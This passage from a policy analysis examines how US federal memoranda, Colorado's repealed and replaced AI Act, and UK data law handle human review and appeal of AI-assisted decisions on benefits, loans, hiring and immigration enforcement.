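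A Michigan system at the far end of this range falsely accused thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud, and some reported fines of up to $100,000. Martin and colleagues accepted that notice, human review and an opt-out may suit a system like that. They objected to rules that apply the same duties, all or none, to very different tools. If many claimants opted out of software that only checks forms for blank answers, the agency would have to run two processes, and everyone might wait longer.

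Martin and colleagues also pointed out that human-run processes often work badly. Before the pandemic, 97% of unemployment claimants received their first payment on time, but the share fell below 60% when applications surged. In 2022, nearly half of the refusals in the federal food assistance programme were wrong or came without proper notice. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court held that the procedure the government owes a person depends partly on the risk of error and the cost of further safeguards. Martin and colleagues wanted the same approach for AI, with more scrutiny for more autonomous systems and regular human checks of randomly sampled outputs.

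They were writing about OMB's November 2023 draft, which covered AI that would "meaningfully influence" a benefits decision. The final text was narrower, and in a closing note they welcomed its clearer scope but still objected to the on-off structure. Software that reads forms or looks for blanks would almost certainly not be covered under the final "principal basis" test, so their most persuasive examples no longer applied. The words "where practicable" also meant that an agency did not have to run two complete systems if doing so was impracticable.

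Most federal AI probably assists people rather than acting alone. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) found that more than 60% of answers to the 2024 inventory's question about whether a system could act without direct human involvement were "no". Systems that assist people can still cause harm. Some Social Security models pick out disability claims for quick approval, while others mark decisions for closer review. Das and colleagues argue that such tools shape outcomes before anyone looks at the case, even if an official makes every final decision.

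Another Social Security tool, Insight, alerts staff to possible problems in disability decisions. Analysts use it when they recommend whether to uphold or reverse a judge's decision, and 20% of users surveyed by the agency's inspector general reported inaccurate flags. Tobin-Miyaji considers Insight rights-impacting for this reason. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, supported the list of uses presumed to be rights-impacting in OMB's draft because such systems had already harmed people.

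The case for requiring staff training and human appeals for assistive tools is stronger than the case for requiring an opt-out. Training staff to question Insight's flags costs little and addresses a known fault, and an appeal to a person adds little cost where a programme already has one. But a claimant who opted out of error checking might lose the alert that would have saved her claim. OMB could have kept assistive tools within the rules and limited the opt-out to systems that make or effectively make the decision.

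### The refused benefit application

In version A of the test case, M-24-10 would probably have applied if the agency was federal and its model had learned from data. OMB's list included eligibility for a benefit if the benefit counted as a critical government service, and an employee who confirms a low score in under a minute has probably used it as a principal basis for the refusal. The employee's confirmation would not have removed the applicant's protection, though it might in China or South Korea. The chief AI officer could still have determined that the system was not rights-impacting, but the speed of the check would have been evidence against that.

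The agency would have had to train the employee, tell the applicant about the AI-based refusal and, where practicable, let her appeal to a person. It might also have had to let her choose a human assessment from the start. The same duties would have applied if the software had sent the refusal by itself. In that case, the agency would have breached the oversight rule only if it had decided that such refusals needed a person.

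An extension could have postponed these requirements for up to a year. Just Security noted that the memorandum initially stayed in place after President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, but OMB replaced it that April and gave agencies until April 2026 to apply a new set of safeguards. An applicant whose agency had a full-year extension would therefore never have been entitled to a human review under the 2024 rules.

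## The 2025 US memorandum and the April 2026 deadline

On 3 April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the 2024 rules, keeping most of their technical safeguards but reducing agencies' obligations to the people affected. Federal agencies must still test and monitor AI that is a main basis for an important decision, and offer a human review when appropriate. They no longer have to tell people that AI contributed to a refusal or let them opt out.

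Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the AI. In September 2026, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was still promising to complete impact assessments for systems it was already using. The Department of Homeland Security had exempted 46 AI uses, mostly because it considered that the software only supported its officers' decisions.

### One category of high-impact AI

The new rules are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. Like the 2024 memorandum, it binds federal agencies but gives the public no enforceable rights.

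OMB merged the earlier rights-impacting and safety-impacting classes into one, called high-impact AI. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* describes this as simpler for agencies to assess. OMB kept the test that the AI's output must be a "principal basis" for a decision. The decision must have a legal or other significant effect on the rights and services that the 2024 rules protected, or on health, public safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets such as classified information.

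OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include deciding applications for federal benefits and loans, detecting benefit fraud, screening federal job applicants, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals, and identifying people by their faces or fingerprints for law enforcement.

This presumption is weaker than the one in the 2024 rules, which applied if AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. The 2025 list covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision. Read literally, the list requires an official to determine whether AI is a principal basis, the hardest part of the definition, before the presumption can apply.

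OMB states that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight for the decision or action", so an agency cannot exempt a benefits model from the rules merely by having an employee approve each refusal. But a footnote adds that AI can be part of a process in a listed category without its output being a principal basis for the decision.

The two statements are compatible because the test is how much weight the score carries, not whether an officer is present. But OMB does not tell agencies how to measure that weight. They could check how often officers depart from the software's output. Discussing the same phrase in the 2024 rules, Just Security argued that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor, not the main reason. On that reading, many advisory tools would qualify.

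### What OMB kept and dropped

| Safeguard | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment, testing and monitoring | Required | Kept |
| Training for operators | Required, including on automation bias | Kept, but does not mention automation bias |
| Human oversight | Agency identifies decisions that AI may not make without extra oversight | Oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
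| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | "When appropriate" |
| Notice that AI led to an adverse decision | Required, subject to other law and guidance | Dropped |
| Opt-out | Where practicable, with exceptions | Dropped, except in some pilots |
| Extra time from OMB | Up to one year | No provision |

The oversight clause requires "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". This is nearly circular because it defines the oversight by the kind of AI that needs it. "Intervention" implies that someone can stop or change what the system does, but OMB does not specify whether that person acts before or after the decision, what they must see, or whether they must be able to reverse an individual result. An agency must also have a fail-safe that limits serious harm, but only when this is practicable and fits its existing practices.

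The memorandum's appeal clause requires agencies to give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency can use an existing appeal process and should not burden people unnecessarily. The agency decides when a review is appropriate, and OMB sets no deadline for completing one.

The loss of the notice probably matters more than the loss of the opt-out. Agencies could already refuse an opt-out as impracticable, but the notice told people that there was something to challenge. A claimant who receives an ordinary refusal letter can usually still appeal under the law governing her benefit, but she is much less likely to ask whether a model misread her payslips if nobody has told her that one was used.

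EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) also reports that OMB did not repeat in 2025 its explicit 2024 requirement to check whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups. The 2025 impact assessment must cover data about legally protected groups and plans to reduce harm. An individual reviewer would struggle to find such a disparity because she sees one case at a time.

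### Deciding that AI is not a principal basis

An agency can keep using a system without the safeguards if it finds that the system is not high-impact, runs it as a pilot, or waives the requirements.

Finding that a use does not meet the definition of high-impact AI takes the least effort. For a use in one of the 15 categories, an official explains the finding in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. In 2024, the chief AI officer had to make this determination and report it to OMB within 30 days. Now the chief AI officer only has to receive the explanation, but can overrule the finding later. The agency must also publish a summary of its reasons.

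Homeland Security has relied heavily on such findings. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 high-impact uses in the department's January 2026 inventory, 108 that were not high-impact, and 46 that the department presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. The department therefore exempted 47% of the 97 uses that it might have had to treat as high-impact. It exempted most of the 46 on the grounds that the technology supported a decision without being the principal basis for it.

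One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants. Officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the department's deportation agency, use it to find people. The department's explanation is that ELITE produces only addresses, which officers review before deciding what to do. That could be a good reason if officers check each address against another source. If they usually go straight to the address on the screen, the software largely determines whose home they visit.

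In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) rejects the department's reasoning altogether. Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues that officers cannot judge a case independently once they have seen the AI's output, because they cannot forget it. The system also determines which information they see.

Taken that far, the argument would make almost any search tool high-impact. It is more convincing for Froude's main example, a border surveillance tower that detects people on camera and alerts agents. The department exempted the tower because it "merely alerts" agents to objects. But agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go and whom they stop. It would be better to test whether the officer would probably have acted differently without the tool's output than whether a human makes the final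 decision.

This practice predates M-25-21. Just Security found that, under the 2024 rules, Homeland Security had often treated a tool as outside the rules if a person reviewed its output. OMB has stated that human oversight does not settle whether a tool is covered, but the department has still reached similar results by relying on the words "principal basis".

Other agencies have read the definition narrowly. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes a dispute over a Small Business Administration (SBA) pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, considered the system high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent. The agency had also left the pilot out of its public inventory. The inspector general has the better argument, because fraud detection is one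 of OMB's presumed categories and a flag could start an investigation. However, the flag might not be a principal basis for any penalty if investigators examine the loan from scratch.

The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

### Pilots and waivers

OMB exempts pilots from the minimum safeguards on four conditions:

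1. the pilot is limited in scale and duration;
2. the chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally;
3. when possible, people can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice;
4. the agency still applies the safeguards where practicable.

The exemption has no limit on how many months a trial can last or how many people it can involve. It is reasonable for a short trial, since an agency has to try a tool to learn how it works in practice, but it makes less sense for a tool already in routine use.

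ICE moved its licence plate tracking tool back to pilot status in the inventory update that Homeland Security posted in July 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE gave no reason for the change and deleted its answers about safeguards, which had all read "in-progress". ICE may have reduced the tool to a small trial, but if agents were still using it much as before, the new label removed duties without reducing the risk.

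The conditions for a waiver are much the same as in 2024. The chief AI officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB and certify it again every year. A finding that the system was never high-impact requires less paperwork, so an agency has a reason to prefer it.

Agencies can restrict waivers further. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review. By contrast, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a directive that took effect that September and lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses.

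Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Wilkinson that such a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date. But the directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so on paper the officer cannot use one to avoid OMB's conditions for waiving the high-impact safeguards. Such waivers matter more for the department's own additional rules, where OMB's reporting duties may not apply.

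### The record since April 2026

Agencies were behind before the April 2026 deadline. They had to publish plans for complying with M-25-21 by the end of September 2025, but FedScoop found only about 20 plans, and agencies' progress on high-impact uses varied widely. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reported that several parts of the Justice Department had not completed their assessments, which they described as in progress.

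By 3 April 2026, agencies had to document the safeguards for each high-impact use or safely discontinue it. Homeland Security posted its update in July, three months late. By then it had filled in most of the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses, of which it had more than 50. FedScoop's comparison with the January version shows how uneven the changes were:

| System | Change | Explanation or safeguards reported |
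|---|---|---|
| Identity app for travellers, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) | No longer high-impact | No reason given; earlier safeguard answers deleted |
| Visa database, US Citizenship and Immigration Services | No longer high-impact | Described as an advanced search function |
| Answer Engine, an airport security screening tool | Now high-impact | Safeguards described; appeal "not applicable" |
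| Translation tool, ICE | Now listed as deployed, with a June 2025 start date | Risks and safeguards described |
| Hurricane Score, ICE | Retired | None needed after retirement |

It is hard to tell whether the department downgraded the two systems to correct overcautious labels or to avoid the safeguards. It explained its decision on the visa database, which gives outsiders a claim to check, but gave no explanation for the travellers' app.

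ICE retired the Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases continued. It also retired a system that scored job applicants' CVs, which it had introduced only in January 2026. If ICE has stopped scoring people, retiring the systems protects them better than an appeal would. But FedScoop does not report why ICE retired either system, so the deadline may not have been the reason.

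The appeal field for Answer Engine is more worrying. Bowman pointed out that an error could lead to someone missing a flight or being held. An appeal might make little sense if the software only helps staff look up screening procedures, but the department had classed the tool as high-impact, so it should at least have explained why nobody affected needed a way to contest the outcome.

Audits have mostly examined paperwork and governance. In February 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Homeland Security's AI inventory contained the required information. EconoTimes notes that this finding did not establish whether the systems were accurate or how they affected people. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the department and ICE have not met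 even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

The inventories may also omit systems altogether, and a safeguard that depends on an agency's own list cannot protect people from a tool missing from it. Homeland Security's inspector general found 66 AI uses that the department had recorded internally but left out of its public reporting without formal justification. Lawfare describes records, which advocacy groups obtained through a lawsuit, showing that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory listed 23. These figures predate M-25-21, and some omissions may have been legitimate.

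A Treasury inspector general reviewed data testing for five high-impact AI uses at the IRS. *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that only one had documents describing the tests. IRS managers said staff had done the checks without writing them down.

The IRS also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. If any of those systems lacked an assessment in the meantime, and the IRS had not waived the requirement, OMB's rule required the agency to switch it off. Neither Bracken's report nor the published accounts of the other audits mention OMB forcing an agency to switch off a system.

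None of this evidence measures human review itself. An agency that answers "yes" in the inventory's appeal field reports that a process exists, but not whether anyone used it, whether the reviewer looked at the evidence, or whether any wrong decision was corrected. OMB could learn much more by asking each agency how many people requested a review, how long they waited and how many decisions the reviewers reversed. A low number of requests might mean that people did not know AI was involved.

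### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a smartphone app that ICE and CBP agents use to identify people they stop. The app compares a photo of someone's face with records in government databases, and it can also use fingerprints and photos of identity documents. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that agents had pulled images from these databases while detaining suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters.

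The app is a good test of M-25-21 because Homeland Security accepts that it is high-impact. The timing of human review is also crucial. If the app matches a citizen to the record of someone with a deportation order, agents may detain her within minutes. An appeal a month later could correct the record but not undo the detention, so the agent needs to question the match before acting on it.

ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025. In January 2026, the app's inventory entry showed that ICE had not completed an impact assessment or set up monitoring for violations of privacy and civil liberties. FedScoop reported that the app also had no appeal process and no fail-safe to limit serious harm, and MeriTalk reported that training for agents was still under development. Agents were already using the app on people, but these gaps did not necessarily breach OMB's April deadline, which was still over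 two months away.

The department's June 2026 update, posted in July, gives a more reassuring answer on monitoring: "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." EconoTimes notes that the entry gives no monitoring results or accuracy rate. ICE states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates. CBP may test them thoroughly, but to decide how far to trust a match, an ICE agent needs to know how often matches are wrong. It is unclear whether ICE has since created an appeal process.

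In a letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025), a coalition objected that ICE had not carried out a privacy assessment specifically for the app. Privacy officers at ICE and CBP had decided that existing documents covered it. CBP confirmed in October 2025 that agents were using the app, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. By January 2026, Democratic lawmakers wanted to limit misuse of the app, FedScoop reported. Illinois's attorney general filed a complaint that month, which the immigrant rights group Just Futures Law (2026) cites in its guide to the app.

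No court appears to have ruled on Mobile Fortify. The closest recent decision concerns a local police detective in Florence, Kentucky, who allegedly relied on a face match alone to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio as a cheque fraud suspect. Police arrested and jailed him, but prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

In November 2026, a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective could not claim immunity at that stage.

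The judge's test was whether the detective had any evidence besides the face match. This is better than testing whether a person was involved, since the detective plainly was. The complaint also alleges that his department's policy already treated face matches only as leads, so such a policy does not ensure that officers follow it. But this is an early ruling by one trial judge about a criminal arrest by local police. Another court could treat a brief immigration stop differently, and suing federal agents for damages is generally harder.

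### The refused benefit application

In version A of the test case, M-25-21 would apply if the agency is federal and its model learned from data. OMB presumes that AI used to decide applications for critical benefits is high-impact. As under the 2024 rules, the employee's quick confirmation probably makes the score a principal basis for the refusal, and her involvement does not by itself exempt the system.

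The agency would then have to train the employee, provide suitable oversight and, when appropriate, give the applicant a timely human review. It would not have to tell the applicant that AI had contributed to the refusal. The applicant could request a review based on the rejection letter alone, but would not know to ask the most useful question, whether the employee had considered anything besides the score.

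The agency could also have decided beforehand that the system was not high-impact because an employee makes every decision. That reason should fail under OMB's text unless the employee relies substantially on something other than the score. The applicant could look for the published summary of the agency's finding, but she could not use M-25-21 to challenge it in court.

If the system sent the refusal itself, the agency could hardly deny that the score was a principal basis for the decision. It would owe the applicant the same review, when appropriate, but M-25-21 does not clearly require a person to make the initial decision. The agency could still try to call the system a pilot, but then it should, when possible, have told her about the AI in advance and let her opt out. It would not have to do this for a system in full use.

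## Colorado's 2024 AI Act and its repeal

The federal memoranda bind only federal agencies, so rules for private employers, banks and landlords have come from the states. Colorado was the first to pass a broad law. Its 2024 AI Act would have let people appeal to a human when AI contributed to an adverse decision about a job, a loan, a home or an important service. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 and its repeal two years later, before any of its duties applied. Most opponents objected to the Act's duties to prevent discrimination, and few mentioned the right to appeal.

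### What the Act promised after a refusal

The Act covered decisions about education, employment, financial services, essential government services, healthcare, housing, insurance and legal services. As signed, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required only that AI be a "substantial factor" in the decision, so a company could not have avoided the Act just by having an employee approve each refusal.

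If the decision was adverse, the deployer had to give the person three things:

1. the principal reasons, including how far and in what way the AI contributed, what types of data it processed and where the data came from;
2. a chance to correct any wrong personal data that the system had processed;
3. a chance to appeal, with human review "if technically feasible".

The condition of technical feasibility would have excused very few companies from human review. Even a bank whose model was too complex to explain could have had an employee review a loan application, because the employee could decide it without understanding the model. Companies could not have refused review because of its cost, whereas the 2024 federal rules required human review only "where practicable".

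The deployer did not have to offer an appeal if doing so was not in the consumer's best interest, such as when a delay might endanger her life or safety. For example, waiting for an appeal could harm a patient whose emergency treatment was chosen by software. But the exception was not limited to emergencies, and the company that had made the adverse decision would initially have decided whether an appeal was in the consumer's best interest.

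The Act's main weakness was that it set no standard for the review. It did not require the reviewer to have training, authority to override the system or access to the original application, and it set no deadline. The same employee who had confirmed a refusal could have heard the appeal. The attorney general had power to make rules that might have filled some of these gaps.

A company could also leave trade secrets out of its reasons, though it had to tell the person that it was withholding information and on what basis.

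### The appeal among the wider duties

The Act's central duty was to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, age or disability. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and after any substantial modification, and report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it.

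The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists offering an appeal among the steps a deployer had to take to be presumed to have used reasonable care. A company that ignored appeals would have breached the appeal clause and also lost that presumption if the attorney general accused it of discrimination.

However, people did not have to allege discrimination to appeal. A loan applicant whose lender had recorded only half her income could have used the same procedure as one who suspected racial bias.

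The Act's exemptions differed in whether companies still had to offer a human appeal. Some companies with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk programme and impact assessments, but they still had to offer appeals. Insurers already subject to Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms counted as fully compliant, whether or not those rules included a human appeal. Banks and credit unions qualified for similar treatment only if their regulators' guidance was at least substantially equivalent to the Act and required them to audit for discrimination.

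Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it if a company ignored her appeal. The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) filed by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, puts the penalty at $20,000 per violation.

### The arguments in 2024

Legislators added the appeal by amendment, and the Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, objected to it in a letter to Polis that The Colorado Sun (2024) obtained. The association argued that consumers could not know whether an algorithm had discriminated against them, so they could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse". It said this would burden companies and discourage developers from doing business in the state.

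The association read the clause correctly, but it is hard to see how a narrower appeal would work, because applicants usually cannot tell whether a refusal was mistaken until someone has looked at it. The worry about volume is more reasonable, since an employer that uses software to reject thousands of applicants could receive many appeals. South Korea's experience with credit scores suggests that most people would not appeal, though rejected job applicants might be more inclined to, especially if it took only a click.

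Other business groups focused on cost and scope. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Polis to veto the bill, arguing that legislators had rushed it and that a patchwork of state laws would deter small businesses from using AI. Its letter does not mention human review.

The software industry group BSA (2024) proposed limiting the Act to systems designed or modified for the purpose of *making* an important decision, which would have removed the words "substantial factor". An employer could then have argued that rejected applicants had no right to appeal because its software only ranked them and a manager made the decision. For someone refused after a one-minute check, this edit could have mattered more than any change to the appeal clause.

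Polis signed the bill "with reservations". According to DLA Piper (2024), he objected that discrimination laws normally prohibit discriminatory conduct, but this one regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent". He also thought it created a complex compliance regime and shared the Chamber's concern about a patchwork. None of these reservations concerned human review. He urged legislators to improve the Act before it took effect.

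Consumer groups supported the right to appeal but doubted that companies would comply. Consumer Reports, in *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*, welcomed the rights to an explanation, a correction and an appeal, and called for aggressive enforcement to deter "bad faith interpretations". Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Colorado Sun that the enforcement provisions were very weak and the exemptions for small businesses and trade secrets too generous. He still considered the bill as good as he could have hoped for.

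### Delay, federal opposition and repeal

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Polis signs the Act, which is due to apply from 1 February 2026 |
| August 2025 | Legislators postpone it to 30 June 2026 |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump issues an order that singles out the Act |
| 17 March 2026 | A working group convened by Polis proposes a narrower law |
| 9 April 2026 | xAI sues Colorado's attorney general |
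| 24 April 2026 | The US government joins the lawsuit on xAI's side |
| 27 April 2026 | A federal magistrate judge suspends enforcement |
| 1 May 2026 | Legislators introduce a replacement bill |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs the replacement, repealing the Act |

In May 2025, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and several members of Congress asked legislators to delay the Act until January 2027, according to xAI's complaint. Weiser called the Act "really problematic" in August. A bill in that month's special session would have repealed most of it, but legislators could agree only on a five-month delay.

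The December 2025 order raised a different objection, claiming that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal outcomes between groups. It also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Weiser had criticized the Act himself, but said he would go to court if the administration withheld federal funding from Colorado because of it.

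The federal government repeated the argument when it joined xAI's lawsuit. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) describes this as the first time it had joined a challenge to a state AI law. Its complaint, quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, alleged that the Act pressured deployers to adjust their systems whenever results differed between demographic groups. Whatever its merits, that claim has little bearing on the appeal to a human reviewer, since an employee can correct an applicant's income without knowing her race.

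The replacement bill took two weeks to become law. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) traces the bill's approach to the March proposal, which focused on transparency and notice. Negotiators discussed who should be liable for discrimination. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the proposal made developers liable if a deployer used their product as designed, and deployers liable if they modified it or used it in ways the developer had not intended.

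The new law drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It keeps the right to human review and adds a definition, but requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The signed text of the 2024 Act also contained a right to human review, although Levi and Ghaemmaghami write that it did not.

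Human review probably survived because the governor's and the federal government's main objections concerned discrimination, and legislators could address them without changing the right to appeal. Levi and Ghaemmaghami add that a right to human review helps Colorado present the new statute as consumer protection rather than as a law against AI.

Federal criticism of the Act continued after its repeal. In *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Sequeira (2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal still named the Act.

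### Where the lawsuit stands

xAI's case was still open in mid-November 2026, with no ruling on the constitutional claims. The company argues, among other things, that the Act violated its freedom of speech by forcing it to change the answers of its chatbot, Grok. It does not consider itself a deployer under the Act, so its complaint puts only the developers' duties at issue. The appeal was a deployer's duty.

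The April order nevertheless suspended enforcement of the whole Act, as both sides had asked. Weiser may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs before the court rules on a request by xAI for a preliminary injunction, or in the 14 days afterwards. The order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, and its wording does not limit the protection to xAI. Read literally, it would stop Weiser from acting against a Colorado employer that refused every request for human review in January 2027.

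xAI had not filed its request by 16 November, when the Clearinghouse last updated its record of the case. The only activity since April was an attorney's withdrawal in October. The order gave the company 28 days to file, but it is ambiguous about when that period starts. Davis Wright Tremaine counted from the signing of the new law and arrived at a deadline of 11 June, which passed without a filing. The period may instead start when the attorney general adopts final rules under the new law. That reading fits the quiet docket better, since he had scheduled a hearing on his proposed rules for 26 October.

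If xAI never files, Weiser would presumably have to ask the court to lift the order. Until then, the case affects human review much more broadly than anything xAI asked for would.

### Similar bills in other states

Senator Robert Rodriguez, the main sponsor of Colorado's bill, told The Colorado Sun that a Connecticut bill had influenced it. The Connecticut bill failed in 2024, reportedly because the governor threatened a veto. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025 that included a right of appeal, but the governor vetoed it.

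Connecticut passed a different law in June 2026, covering hiring software, companion chatbots, the most advanced AI models and synthetic content. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October, employers there cannot cite their use of an automated system as a defense against a discrimination claim. They must also disclose in official layoff notices whether AI or other technological change caused the job losses. More detailed disclosures about hiring software become mandatory in October 2027.

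Mills does not list a human appeal among the duties. This suggests that a rejected job applicant in Connecticut will learn more about the software but will not gain a right to have a person reconsider her application. The evidence is weak, however, because the article misdescribes parts of Colorado's new law.

### The refused application

In version B of the test case, the 2024 Act would have covered the bank's refusal whether or not an employee confirmed it, because the score was a basis for the decision. The bank would have had to explain the score's role, let the applicant correct her data and offer an appeal. It could hardly have claimed that human review was infeasible, since an employee had already handled the application. But the same employee could have refused her again after spending another minute on the appeal. The bank might have avoided these requirements if its regulators'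 guidance was strict enough.

Whether the Act covered Version A is less certain. It listed essential government services, but it defined a deployer as a person "doing business" in Colorado, which may not include a state benefits agency. The Act did not apply to AI acquired for a federal agency, except in decisions about jobs or housing.

An applicant refused in December 2026 has none of these rights. She may still have an opt-out under Colorado's separate privacy law, if that law covers the organisation that refused her. Davis Wright Tremaine says a business must honour an opt-out from profiling if a human only reviewed the automated result, but can deny one if the human was more involved. A one-minute confirmation looks more like review than involvement. To avoid the score, however, she would have had to opt out before the decision.

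## Human involvement as a way out of the rules in the United Kingdom and California

The United Kingdom and California both adopted rules in 2025 that apply only when no person plays a real part in a decision. A company can avoid these rules by having employees make the decisions, so the definition of human involvement largely determines which decisions the rules cover. The UK rules took full effect on 5 February 2026, and businesses in California must comply from 1 January 2027.

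If a UK lender refused someone a loan after an employee glanced at her score, she would probably still have a right to a human review. In California, the new rules would rarely help an applicant in the same position, because the state's privacy law exempts most of the data that banks use for consumer lending.

### The UK's move from restriction to permission

When the UK left the EU, it kept a version of the GDPR, including Article 22's general restriction on solely automated decisions. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with four new ones, 22A to 22D. Organisations can now let software make most of these decisions, provided they give people certain safeguards. For example, an online lettings platform can reject a tenant automatically without her explicit consent.

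The platform still needs a general legal ground for using her data. The Act rules out only one ground for automated decisions, "recognised legitimate interest", which covers purposes the law has approved in advance as being in the public interest.

Much of the old restriction still applies to sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. Software may make a significant decision using such data only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind the decision, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is also necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. This applies even if the decision is based only partly on sensitive data, so a single field about disability could make the rule apply to a whole benefits model.

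Companies can also avoid this stricter rule by involving a person in the decision. They have more to gain from doing so when the data is sensitive, because they may avoid a ban rather than only the safeguards that apply to decisions using ordinary data.

The Act has separate rules for the police and the intelligence services. Police forces may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions fall outside the rules if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" the result, even if nobody uses that opportunity.

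### What the UK regulator counts as meaningful

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define *meaningful*, though it tells organisations to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. With Parliament's approval, ministers can specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. A minister could therefore exempt many loan refusals from the rules by specifying that an employee's confirmation of a credit score counts.

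The regulator has tried to fill the gap with draft guidance. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

1. assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence the outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
4. have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
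5. take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should check every decision, not only a sample, and must do so before the organisation applies it. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement.

The organisation should also keep a record of how the person was involved. The regulator uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The draft uses "should" for both the five criteria and the record, so an organisation that keeps no record has not automatically broken the law.

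A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* shows how strict the test can be. A recruitment tool rates candidates red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can read everyone's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated. It judges each decision separately, so the manager's attention to the green candidates does not take those rejections outside the rules.

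The case study reflects what the regulator found at real employers, where managers often seemed unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' answers. The regulator also cites a survey of 1,000 recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of respondents said they fully automated rejections.

An organisation can also avoid the rules if its software does not make a decision. In the regulator's view, a decision requires some evaluation of personal data. A website that accepts only certain payment cards just applies a rule that a person has set. A lender could make the same argument about a minimum age, but not about a credit score, because calculating the score is an evaluation.

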